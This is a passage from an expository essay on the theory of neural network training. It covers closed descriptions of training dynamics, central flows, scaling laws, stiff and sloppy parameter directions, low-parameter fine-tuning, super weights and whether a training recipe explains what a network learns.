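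Unlike u and q, the overlaps let an observer predict the effect of deleting a hidden unit, because removing that unit's overlaps leaves a complete description of the smaller network. But the overlaps aren't enough to predict the effect of deleting a particular input weight. Which interventions an observer can predict depends on which quantities the description keeps, and a closed description may still leave out the ones needed.

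### Testing whether a description is closed

Each of these examples came from finding the right quantities for one kind of network. Wang and colleagues prove three theorems about what any closed description must satisfy. The first two assume that training is a smooth, continuous motion without randomness, and that the chosen quantities vary smoothly with the weights and independently of one another.

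Their first theorem concerns a network's outputs on a fixed set of training inputs. How fast these outputs change depends on what Wang and colleagues call the learning operator, a table of how much a training step that corrects one output moves each output. In the one-input linear network, this table is the single number q. The outputs form a closed description for every choice of loss if and only if any two weight settings that produce the same outputs also have the same learning operator. The two networks with u = 1 violate this condition.

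If outputs are not enough, other quantities are needed, and the second theorem gives a test for any candidate set. The set is closed if and only if any two weight settings that give the quantities the same values also give them the same rates of change. This nearly restates the definition of "closed". It is useful for checking a candidate set but doesn't supply one.

A closed description might need as many numbers as the network has weights, so the third theorem addresses how many quantities are needed. Its first part follows a fixed number of quantities through a series of ever larger networks. It assumes that the quantities' starting values and equations of motion approach limits as the networks grow, and that small differences in the quantities cause at most proportionate differences in their rates of change. Over a fixed period of training, the quantities then approach the limiting solution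 as the networks grow. The second part shows that reconstructing a given set of outputs exactly requires at least as many quantities as there are independent ways in which a small change in the weights can alter those outputs.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a ReLU network that has 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, trained on only the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Each neuron is either on or off for each input, and the neurons fell into three groups by their on-off patterns. Five averages describe each group, such as the average product of a neuron's input and output weights. The resulting 15 numbers form a closed description, meaning that their changes during training can be calculated from those numbers alone. Over a short stretch of training, calculations with the 15 numbers matched the full 720-parameter calculation to within about 10⁻¹³.

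The match is exact only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs. The 15 numbers are enough to follow how the network learns its outputs for those inputs, but they don't determine its outputs for others. The complete function is a line with up to 240 bends, and each bend has a position and a change of slope that can vary independently. By the third theorem, a smooth description that recovers the whole function exactly for a broad class of networks of this form needs at least 480 numbers, which is two-thirds of the number of parameters.

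### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to avoid tracking individual weights is to let the number of neurons in each hidden layer go to infinity. Simon and colleagues describe two main outcomes, depending on how quickly the starting weights shrink as the layers get wider. In the "lazy" regime, each weight hardly moves during training, but together these small changes alter the output a great deal. The learning operator stays practically constant, so the outputs on the training examples form a closed description by themselves.

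The one-input linear network has a lazy regime too. If q starts at 100 and u at 0, with a target of 1, q ends at √(100² + 4), or about 100.02, so treating q as constant hardly affects the answer. In the earlier example with equal weights and s = 1, q grew from 0.002 to 2, so treating it as constant would not have worked.

But lazy networks don't learn new features, because their internal activations hardly change. Simon and colleagues add that calculations based on lazy networks often overestimate how many examples an ordinary network needs. In the "rich" regime, a smaller multiplier on the output makes the weights move further, and the network learns features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned from a teacher network with three. With a small multiplier, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier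 300 times as large, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

An observer can still ignore individual neurons in an infinitely wide rich network, but must follow the distribution of the whole population, which can take more than a few numbers to describe.

It is also uncertain how well infinite networks represent real ones. Many theorists believe that practical networks are essentially noisy approximations to infinite ones, much as a fine grid approximates a smooth surface. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. Evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way would count against it.

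### Averaging out the oscillations

Gradient flow assumes tiny steps, and the learning rates people use are often too large for that assumption to hold. The important quantity is the sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction at the current weights. If a loss has constant curvature S along a line, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before.

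Neural networks routinely reach this threshold. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) set out to predict the path of training under these conditions.

The linear network shows why training doesn't diverge. u and q still form a closed description at any step size, but q² − 4u² is no longer constant. Each step multiplies it by (1 − η²(s − u)²)², so large errors shrink it quickly. Near the target, the sharpness is approximately q. Suppose s = 1 and η = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 4, and training starts at u = 0.99 and q = 5. The error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.01 to about 0.9 in a dozen steps. By then the large errors have reduced q, the oscillation dies away, and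 q settles at about 2.9.

In a general network, an oscillation of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore reduces sharpness as well as loss whenever it oscillates. Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations and obtain a smooth path, which they call a central flow. When only one direction is oscillating, it is

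dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w is the list of weights and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They do not need to track each oscillation to find σ². If the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, only one value of σ² holds it at 2/η.

This discards a complicated part of the motion, but the central flow still has as many variables as the network has weights. Cohen and colleagues can simplify the description further for RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. RMSProp keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight, which doubles the number of variables. Later in training, these averages often settle at values that depend only on the current weights. The motion can then be approximately described using the weights alone, with some loss of accuracy.

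Central flows have more direct support from realistic networks than the exact solutions do. Cohen and colleagues tested them on six architectures, including a transformer, using small image and sorting tasks. The flows generally stayed close to the actual path of the weights, but the fit worsened at large learning rates, after extreme spikes and in networks with activation functions whose slope changes abruptly, such as ReLU. The tests also used the entire training set at every step. Large-scale training uses random batches, and extending the method to them remains an open problem. Calculating a central flow takes too much computation for large networks, so the method is useful for understanding training but not for making it more efficient.

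### Scaling laws

For large networks, the best-known regularity came from measurement. Researchers found that a network's final loss on new data falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data or the number of parameters. For computation C, the law has the form

loss ≈ c·C^(−α),

with constants c and α that researchers estimate from finished training runs. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by about 11 per cent. Simon and colleagues treat these scaling laws as evidence that a simple theory may exist, because the loss of such large systems could have been far less orderly.

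A scaling law compares the results of different training runs rather than following the state of any one network over time, so it is not a closed description of training. It holds within a family of architectures, and nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent α in advance from the data and the architecture. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them based on some structure in the data, but haven't settled which is right.

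The laws show that researchers can predict one useful aggregate without a theory of the weights. They don't identify which abilities account for an improvement in the average.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to combine these results into a science they call learning mechanics. As evidence, they cite solvable cases, informative limits, empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings such as the learning rate, and similarities between networks trained differently. The eventual theory should start from the training rule and make numerical predictions about training, internal representations, final weights and performance. They don't expect it to describe everything, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to strict worst-case bounds. Such a theory could meet the previous section's standards of prediction and compactness but contribute little to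 a guarantee.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the programme, including that capable people have worked on a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that successful large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and that established sciences also took decades. This is a reason not to give up, but it isn't evidence that a unified theory exists. The partial results are better evidence for that.

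A harder objection is that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues accept that reaching language models will take a long time, but they point to theories that are already useful despite covering only a small part of the problem. One such theory shows how to scale the learning rate and starting weights so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as a network gets wider. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. But the mathematics concerns very wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

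Critics also argue that equations for weights are too low-level to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which they consider what matters. Simon and colleagues respond by proposing a division of labour, in which learning mechanics explains how internal mechanisms form and interpretability research explains what they do. That seems right, but it means that success in learning mechanics would not by itself explain what a particular model is doing.

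Some people say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. The solvable cases support them. Saxe and colleagues needed to know the strengths of the modes in the data before they could predict anything, and Goldt and colleagues relied on their inputs following a bell curve. No one has found a comparably simple summary of natural language.

The last objection is that AI systems will work out a theory of themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI systems. They add that, whoever finds the theory, one that people can follow would help them oversee AI.

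### How far this reaches practical networks

No one has found a small, exact closed description of how a large language model trains. The known exact descriptions require conditions that this training violates, such as linear units, conveniently distributed inputs, or neurons that never switch on or off. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their five averages per group would work for the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, and they suggest looking for approximate descriptions where exact ones are unavailable.

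Quantities like q² − 4u² also exist in many practical architectures, because different weights can produce the same output. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Simon and colleagues report that each symmetry of this kind produces a quantity that gradient flow conserves and that ordinary training with random batches changes slightly, in predictable ways. These quantities constrain the path of training but don't fully determine it.

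Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task, may come closer to a closed description. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay nearly in the lazy regime during it. If they do, their outputs on the fine-tuning examples are approximately enough to predict how those outputs will change, given a fixed learning operator. But this operator is large. For 10,000 examples with one output number each, it has about 50 million distinct entries, and calculating any one of them exactly requires the gradient of an output with respect to every trainable weight.

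## How many parameters can be ignored

Even when a few aggregate quantities describe training, calculating them can involve every weight in the network. This would matter less if most weights made no difference. Many different parameter settings give exactly the same function, and many more give nearly the same one. But an observer who wants to ignore some parameters must know which ones, and may have to examine them all to find out.

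### Different weights, same function

Swapping hidden neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so all h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 orderings of a layer's h neurons compute the same function. For the 512 neurons in the network that adds modulo 23, h! has 1,167 digits.

Rescaling gives infinitely many more equivalent settings. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true of scaling a whole layer and dividing the next layer's weights by that factor.

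These symmetries only slightly reduce how much an observer must measure. Specifying the order of the neurons takes about 3,900 bits, while the 23,552 weights take about 750,000 bits at 32 bits each. Rescaling leaves one free factor per neuron, which accounts for 512 of the 23,552 dimensions in which the weights can vary. Adding the same amount to all 23 of a neuron's outgoing weights raises every answer's score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, which accounts for another 512 dimensions and brings the total to about 4 per cent.

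An observer can find these symmetries from the network's formula without measuring any weights, but knowing them doesn't let the observer skip any measurements. For example, the overall size of a neuron's incoming weights matters only when multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, and the observer has to measure both to calculate that product.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Most redundancy in networks is approximate. A direction in the space of parameters is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions. A direction is stiff if a small move along it changes the loss a lot, and sloppy if the loss hardly changes. Near a minimum, moving a distance r in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λr². For the loss ½(1000x² + y²), moving 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by 5, while moving the same distance along y raises it by 0.005.

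The one-input linear network, where two numbers replaced 2N weights, is an extreme case. Its loss depends on the weights only through the output u, so at the target one direction is stiff, with curvature q, and the other 2N − 1 are flat. Suppose the network has 100 hidden units and all 200 weights equal 0.1. The stiff direction then raises all 200 weights equally. The other 199 directions are flat, but every weight contributes equally to u, so an observer who measured only half of the hidden units would account for only half of the output. A network can therefore have many sloppy directions and still have no weight that an observer could safely ignore.

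### Gradients in a few stiff directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) studied networks that sort inputs into k classes. Earlier researchers had found that the loss of such networks tends to curve much more sharply along k directions in the space of weights than along the rest. One network in the paper had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and learned to recognise the ten handwritten digits. It had about 90,000 weights and ten high-curvature directions.

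"Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace" measured how much of the gradient lay in the k stiffest directions, those along which the loss curves most. If g is the gradient and g_top is its part within those directions, the fraction is |g_top|²/|g|². It started small and soon rose close to 1, including in larger image classifiers. After about 100 steps, the space spanned by the top ten directions changed little, while the next ten directions kept changing.

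A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about η|g|², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in ten directions, a step using only g_top, the part of g in those directions, should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may take place almost entirely within those directions.

If they were right, the description of training would be small, but finding it would still take a lot of observation. Each stiff direction is a list of about 90,000 numbers, and calculating the ten lists requires the curvature of the loss with respect to all the weights.

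### Restricting training to those directions, or removing them

Song, Ahn and Yun tested the suggestion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Their three main networks were a simple network trained to recognize digits, a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs, and a transformer trained to tell positive from negative sentences. They trained each one normally until its gradient lay almost entirely in the k stiffest directions, and then changed the update rule.

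In one experiment, they kept only the part of each update that lay in the stiff directions, recalculating those directions at every step. The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. In the other, they removed that part and kept the small remainder, and the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training. The networks still had plenty to learn when they switched to these updates, since the convolutional network was getting only about 53 per cent of its training examples right and the transformer about 69 per cent.

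Song and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), which is steep along x and slopes gently along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so 99.75 per cent of the squared gradient lies along x. But x contributes 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.0001, x would halve about every seven steps if nothing disturbed it, and y would take about 6,900 steps to halve.

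In this example, each random batch adds or subtracts 100xy from the loss, which pushes x by 0.005 in one direction or the other when y is 0.5. These pushes move the weights a short way up the wall, and the large gradient along x brings them back. If the weights could move only along x, they would keep moving but make no progress along the floor.

The gradient does lie mostly in a few stiff directions, as the earlier measurements showed and Song and colleagues confirmed. But the formula η|g|² gives the reduction in loss from a single step. Over many steps, the tiny reductions along the sloppy directions add up, while those along the stiff directions mostly undo increases in loss caused by earlier steps.

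Song and colleagues found support for this explanation by switching from random batches to the full training set. The gradient's alignment with the stiff directions disappeared almost at once and returned when they switched back, but the weights followed nearly the same path either way. With large learning rates, the alignment appears even without random batches, because the weights oscillate along the stiff directions. Restricting training to those directions failed in this case too.

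The result also held for Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Song and colleagues measured how far each optimiser moved a transformer's weights per unit of gradient. Plain gradient descent moved them 0.01 in every direction. Adam with momentum moved them an average of 0.0004 along the stiff directions and about 2.7 along the others, and it trained much faster.

*BSFA* (2025) reports a similar difference when the two parts of the update are scaled separately. Making the stiff part larger or smaller barely affected training speed, while changing the rest affected it markedly. The stiff part may still be needed for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without it from the start often matched ordinary SGD, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*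 (2026) derives separate learning-rate limits for updates restricted to the stiff part and updates restricted to the rest, so whether a given update lowers the loss depends partly on its size.

These experiments rule out one small set of directions, but they don't show that learning needs all the others. In the digit network with 90,000 weights, removing ten directions leaves about 89,990, and training might need only a few of those.

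### Dividing the credit among weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed a way to measure how much each weight's movement contributes to learning. Loss Change Allocation multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to a weight by how far that weight moves, and adds up the results along the whole path of training:

L(end) − L(start) = Σ_i ∫ (∂L/∂θ_i) dθ_i.

Each weight θ_i gets one term of the sum. A negative term means the weight's movement lowered the loss. The terms add up to the total change in loss, apart from small numerical errors.

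In the valley example, x's share between any two moments is 500(x_end² − x_start²). If x only jitters around the valley floor, its share stays close to zero, even if the gradient along x is large. The method therefore avoids the mistake of judging a direction's contribution by the size of its gradient.

Lan and colleagues found that the movement of some entire layers during training raised the loss overall. They suggested that these layers might lag behind the others in an oscillating process. This doesn't show that the layers can be ignored, because the method measures how a weight's movement changed the loss, not what the weight does in the finished network. A weight that never moves scores zero, even if the network depends on its starting value. The method also requires following every weight throughout training, so an observer can't use it to decide in advance which ones to leave out.

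### Training in random directions

Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many directions training needs if someone picks them at random. They start from a list of D random weights, θ₀, and allow only changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d trainable numbers. They increase d until training first finds a good solution, and call that value of d the problem's intrinsic dimension. They measured it for image recognition and for tasks in which a network learns by reinforcement.

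Random directions can work because the good solutions may form a very large set. In a room, a long straight line in a random direction will hit a wall but will almost certainly miss a thin wire. Similarly, if the solutions fill all but m of the D dimensions, a random slice with m dimensions has a reasonable chance of meeting them. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. For the one-input linear network, the solutions are all the settings with u = s, which fill 2N − 1 dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

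An experiment can give a larger number. If the linear network starts very close to zero, moving a distance t in a random direction makes u equal to t² times a constant, which is as likely to be negative as positive. One random direction therefore contains a solution for a positive target only about half the time. With many hidden units, the plane spanned by two random directions contains one about 85 per cent of the time.

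Researchers can choose the directions without looking at any trained weights, so this is one of the few cases where they can identify in advance what to leave out. But they leave out directions, not weights, so every weight still changes and training still runs the whole network. The resulting d numbers, together with the random table and the starting weights, completely specify the trained network. They would be a poor explanation of it, because each number is spread across all the weights in a random pattern, and reading the numbers does not reveal features or circuits.

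Some directions work better than random ones for training. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how strongly a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights. Training worked in about 300 directions along which initial differences shrink, but needed around 4,000 directions along which initial differences stay almost unchanged. The paper calls the second group the "bulk", a word that Song and colleagues use for everything outside the stiff directions. An observer can find these groups only after a training run, so couldn't have used them to avoid following that run.

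### Thirteen trainable numbers

Fine-tuning can require very few parameters. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite a 2021 result in which RoBERTa achieved 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning with only 200 randomly projected parameters, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. The team used reinforcement learning on maths problems to fine-tune a version of Qwen2.5, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The table gives its average score on six maths tests. The scores for no training and full training come from an earlier paper by another team.

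| Trainable numbers | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| 7,615,487,488 (all) | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes, gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

Their method builds on LoRA, a common technique that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest LoRA update has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. Morris and colleagues reduce this by using the contents of W itself. Singular value decomposition splits W into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. They keep the two strongest patterns and train only how to remix them:

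W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_u·P_u)Vᵀ.

U and V together hold the input and output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. The P's are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and only the v's change. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, which reduces the total number of parameters that change to 13.

Each trainable number therefore adjusts a huge number of weights at once, in a pattern produced by the original training. The 13 numbers act through billions of fixed ones, much as a page number can lead a reader to a passage without containing any of its text. The count of 13 measures how much has to be added to this particular model and gives very little information about how much the model contains. Computing U, Σ and V also requires every entry of the matrices involved, although a computer can do this without anyone understanding those entries.

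The training method also matters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning with 13 numbers reached 91 per cent, while training the model to copy worked solutions reached 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues think this is because copying requires the model to absorb many irrelevant details of each solution. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. How much the model improved is less clear, because the paper gives its score before training as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another.

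Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the knowledge it needed, and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Several of their findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to get close to their best scores. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, which would make Qwen especially easy to adjust. All the tests were in mathematics, so fine-tuning that teaches a model new facts may need far more parameters.

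### Removing and rounding weights

Pruning tests whether a network needs all its weights by setting some of them to zero. Subramanian and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers removed between 30 and 50 per cent of the weights of pretrained transformers, smallest first, without retraining them. Beyond a certain point, performance collapsed. Choosing weights this way requires reading the size of every weight, but not knowing what any of them does.

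Storing weights less precisely changes nearly all of them slightly. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights and activations in several models' main matrix multiplications from 16 bits to 8. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. The perplexity of Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, rose only from 5.68 to 5.83 on Wikipedia text.

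Stiff and sloppy directions help explain how a network can tolerate so many small changes. Suppose 10 of a network's 90,000 directions have a curvature of 1,000 and the others are flat. A move of length 0.1 along one of the ten raises the loss by 5. A move of the same length in a random direction raises it by about 0.0006 on average, because hardly any of the movement is along the stiff directions. Rounding errors are unlikely to line up with a few stiff directions, even though they aren't truly random.

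An observer could therefore get by with a rough measurement of each weight. This doesn't show that the observer could leave weights out, because rounding keeps large weights large, and the observer has to measure a weight before rounding it.

### A weight that has to stay

Yu and colleagues also found that removing a single weight could ruin a model. In Llama-7B, this weight is in the third layer, in a matrix that feeds the output of one processing stage into the model's main stream of activations. When they set it to zero, the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept this weight and removed 7,000 of the largest other weights, including some larger than this one, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

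Such parameters are called super weights. Most of the models examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one, which then passes through all the later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. One effect is that common words such as "the" become less likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9 per cent.

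Losing the enormous activation explains only part of the damage from removing the weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two language models with a separate, protected channel for working out their answers, where a similar activation also formed. This suggests that such activations serve a purpose and aren't just an accident of the usual architecture, though both models were small, with no more than 290 million parameters.

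Super weights also make rounding harder. A simple rounding method spaces its levels evenly between the smallest and largest values. With 127 steps between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.016 apart. If one value is 1,000, they are about 8 apart, and all the ordinary values round to the same level. In OLMo-7B, rounding to 8 bits raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70. When Yu and colleagues handled the extreme activation separately, at higher precision, perplexity rose only to 7.80.

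A weight that a model can't do without may still be a bad one to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the supposedly critical weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from about 61 to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to about 64 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once. Their explanation is that the critical weights need to change together with the rest of their layer. However, their paper describes the critical weights in one place as the largest and in another as weights found from activations, so it is hard to be sure what the experiment shows about true super weights.

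Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of a matrix, without searching through its weights. If one entry of the matrix produces an enormous output, the position of the input spike gives the entry's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Running the model once on one prompt is enough to look for such spikes. In each layer of Llama-7B, this means recording about 15,000 activations for each piece of text, whereas the matrix has about 45 million weights.

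Looking for super weights by size doesn't work as well. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the positions that Yu and colleagues had published for five models, perplexity rose enormously in all five. They then zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant type in five other models, which had no effect. They conclude that not all language models have super weights, but they searched the second group only by size, so they may have missed some.

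Activations can also mislead researchers about which weights matter. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's website, looked for super weights in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks. All the models had suspicious spikes in their activations, but only one, Qwen3-MoE, stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed the corresponding weights. Some spikes appeared with one prompt but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. Qwen3-MoE's super weights were in three subnetworks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suspects that most mixture-of-experts models lack super weights because their training spreads the work more evenly, but didn't test this.

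An observer can find a super weight while reading almost none of the weights, if they can record activations throughout the model and delete the candidates to check them. Sampling weights at random would be far less effective. A random 1 per cent of Llama-7B's weights would give an excellent estimate of their average size, but would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the super weight.

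## Whether the training recipe explains what was learned

An observer who cannot tell in advance which weights are safe to skip could describe how the trained network came about instead of describing the network itself. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this for both brains and networks.

### The argument from compression

Their argument has four steps:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
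2. A capable network contains a great deal of information about the world, and the world does not compress. So no compact description of the trained network could do what the network does.
3. The recipe is compact.
4. The recipe is therefore the part that people can understand.

The case for step 1 rests mainly on experience. Someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can adapt them to a new problem, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

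Two games illustrate step 2. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly. If a Go game lasts 800 moves, with about 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 100^800 = 10^1600 possible games. A rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599. Lillicrap and Kording add that a player who starts with only a few rules would still improve a lot by learning the rest.

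The number of possible games is weak evidence by itself that good play is hard to summarize. In a simple version of Nim, two players face two heaps of 1,000 stones and take turns removing as many as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. More than 10^600 games are possible, but the second player can always win by making the heaps equal again. For Go, the better evidence is that people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, with little success.

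By 2019, researchers had tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed networks were incomprehensible to people. People know about 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from general principles. A system that matches people at many tasks should therefore be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

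### Why a brain is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain with a few quantities, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities, partly because brain cells, unlike gas atoms, aren't interchangeable. They also argue that a model that could recognise objects would have to contain what the brain knows about objects, which is too much for a short model.

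The online post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* quotes Simon-Pepin Lehalleur on another difference. People discover temperature and pressure by handling ordinary objects, but they can observe a network only through mathematical tools, so they can't easily guess which quantities matter. He thinks the loss is one of them and that there must be others, because otherwise training would be much more chaotic than it is. He concludes, more hopefully, that researchers should look for the missing quantities. The closed descriptions of training in simple networks give his view some support, but they describe how a network learns, whereas the gas analogy for brains concerns how a finished system computes.

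### Recovering a recipe nobody wrote

People know an artificial network's training recipe because they wrote it, which isn't true of the brain's. Lillicrap and Kording expect the brain's recipe to be fairly compact, since the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits (about 750 megabytes), much of it redundant, and most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably store nothing specific to the brain. They suggest that people who study connectomes should concentrate more on large-scale anatomy and repeated wiring patterns, which genes probably specify, than on the exact connections between individual neurons, which are probably learned.

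In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel asked Marblestone why even a perfect map of a brain would explain how it works, since researchers can see every weight of a language model and can explain only very basic circuits in it. Marblestone disagreed, saying that they can explain the model by its architecture, learning rule, initialisation and training data. Patel replied that people know those things because they built the model, and that having a connectome is equivalent to seeing the weights.

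Marblestone answered that neuroscientists should describe brains by their architectures and learning rules anyway. He wants to know how the cortex implements a learning algorithm, and doesn't think he needs to know how it computes "Golden Gate Bridge". He cited Lillicrap and Kording's paper and said that interpretability would never fully capture a network trained on something complicated enough, such as the digits of pi, stock prices or a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule).

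The facts about balloons are a better example of knowledge without a compact description than pi or the cellular automaton, because no short program generates those facts. A short program can generate the digits of pi, and the rule for a cellular automaton may fit on one line, so a network that learned either might have a compact description. For both, the hard part is predicting a distant digit or a later state of the grid without doing the computation.

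When Patel asked why a connectome would reveal the learning algorithm, Marblestone conceded that it wouldn't for researchers who want to simulate a brain from the bottom up. But he thinks it would give a huge number of constraints to those who already have a list of candidate algorithms. For instance, it could show whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the hearing areas the same way it connects to the visual areas, or how many kinds of dopamine neuron there are.

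Both examples are about architecture, the easiest part of an artificial network's recipe to recover from its weights. The sizes of the weight matrices show how many neurons each layer has, but don't directly show the loss, the data or the learning rule. Patel's objection therefore seems right about those three, unless different learning rules leave recognisably different patterns in the wiring.

### The data are the longest part of the recipe

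Step 3 is true only if the recipe excludes the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 410 million weights on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per token and per weight, the tokens take up about 600 gigabytes and the largest model's weights about 0.8 gigabytes. With the data included, the recipe is more than 700 times as long as the largest model.

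Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a person could hear the contents of every training image read out and still not understand the whole collection. They therefore divide the training recipe into principles, which are compact, and data, which nobody can compress, and claim to understand only how the principles turn data into a network. But the principles are the same for a network that recognises birds and one that recognises ships.

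A one-line summary of the data would separate those two, but it can leave out details that matter. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on artificial English that included turning statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all these examples. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and the other goes by word order, for example by moving the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move", and only the main-clause rule produces correct English. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. When 10 per cent of these favoured the main-clause rule, average accuracy on sentences where the rules differ jumped from almost zero to about 80 per cent. The summary "English statements and questions" would have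 been the same before and after this change in the data.

### Compressing one behaviour at a time

Step 2 covers everything a network knows, but an observer often wants to understand a single behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording accept that this may be possible in simple domains. They think people should be able to model the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and that even a lossy model of eye movements could have practical uses.

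Some behaviours of a system that knows a great deal may still have a short description. One sentence can explain how to look up a word in a dictionary, even though no short set of rules generates the entries. A language model might likewise store millions of unrelated facts and retrieve them all in much the same way. The argument from compression rules out a short description that contains the facts, but it allows a short description of how the model retrieves them, or a short answer to a question such as whether the model uses word order.

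### A stricter standard

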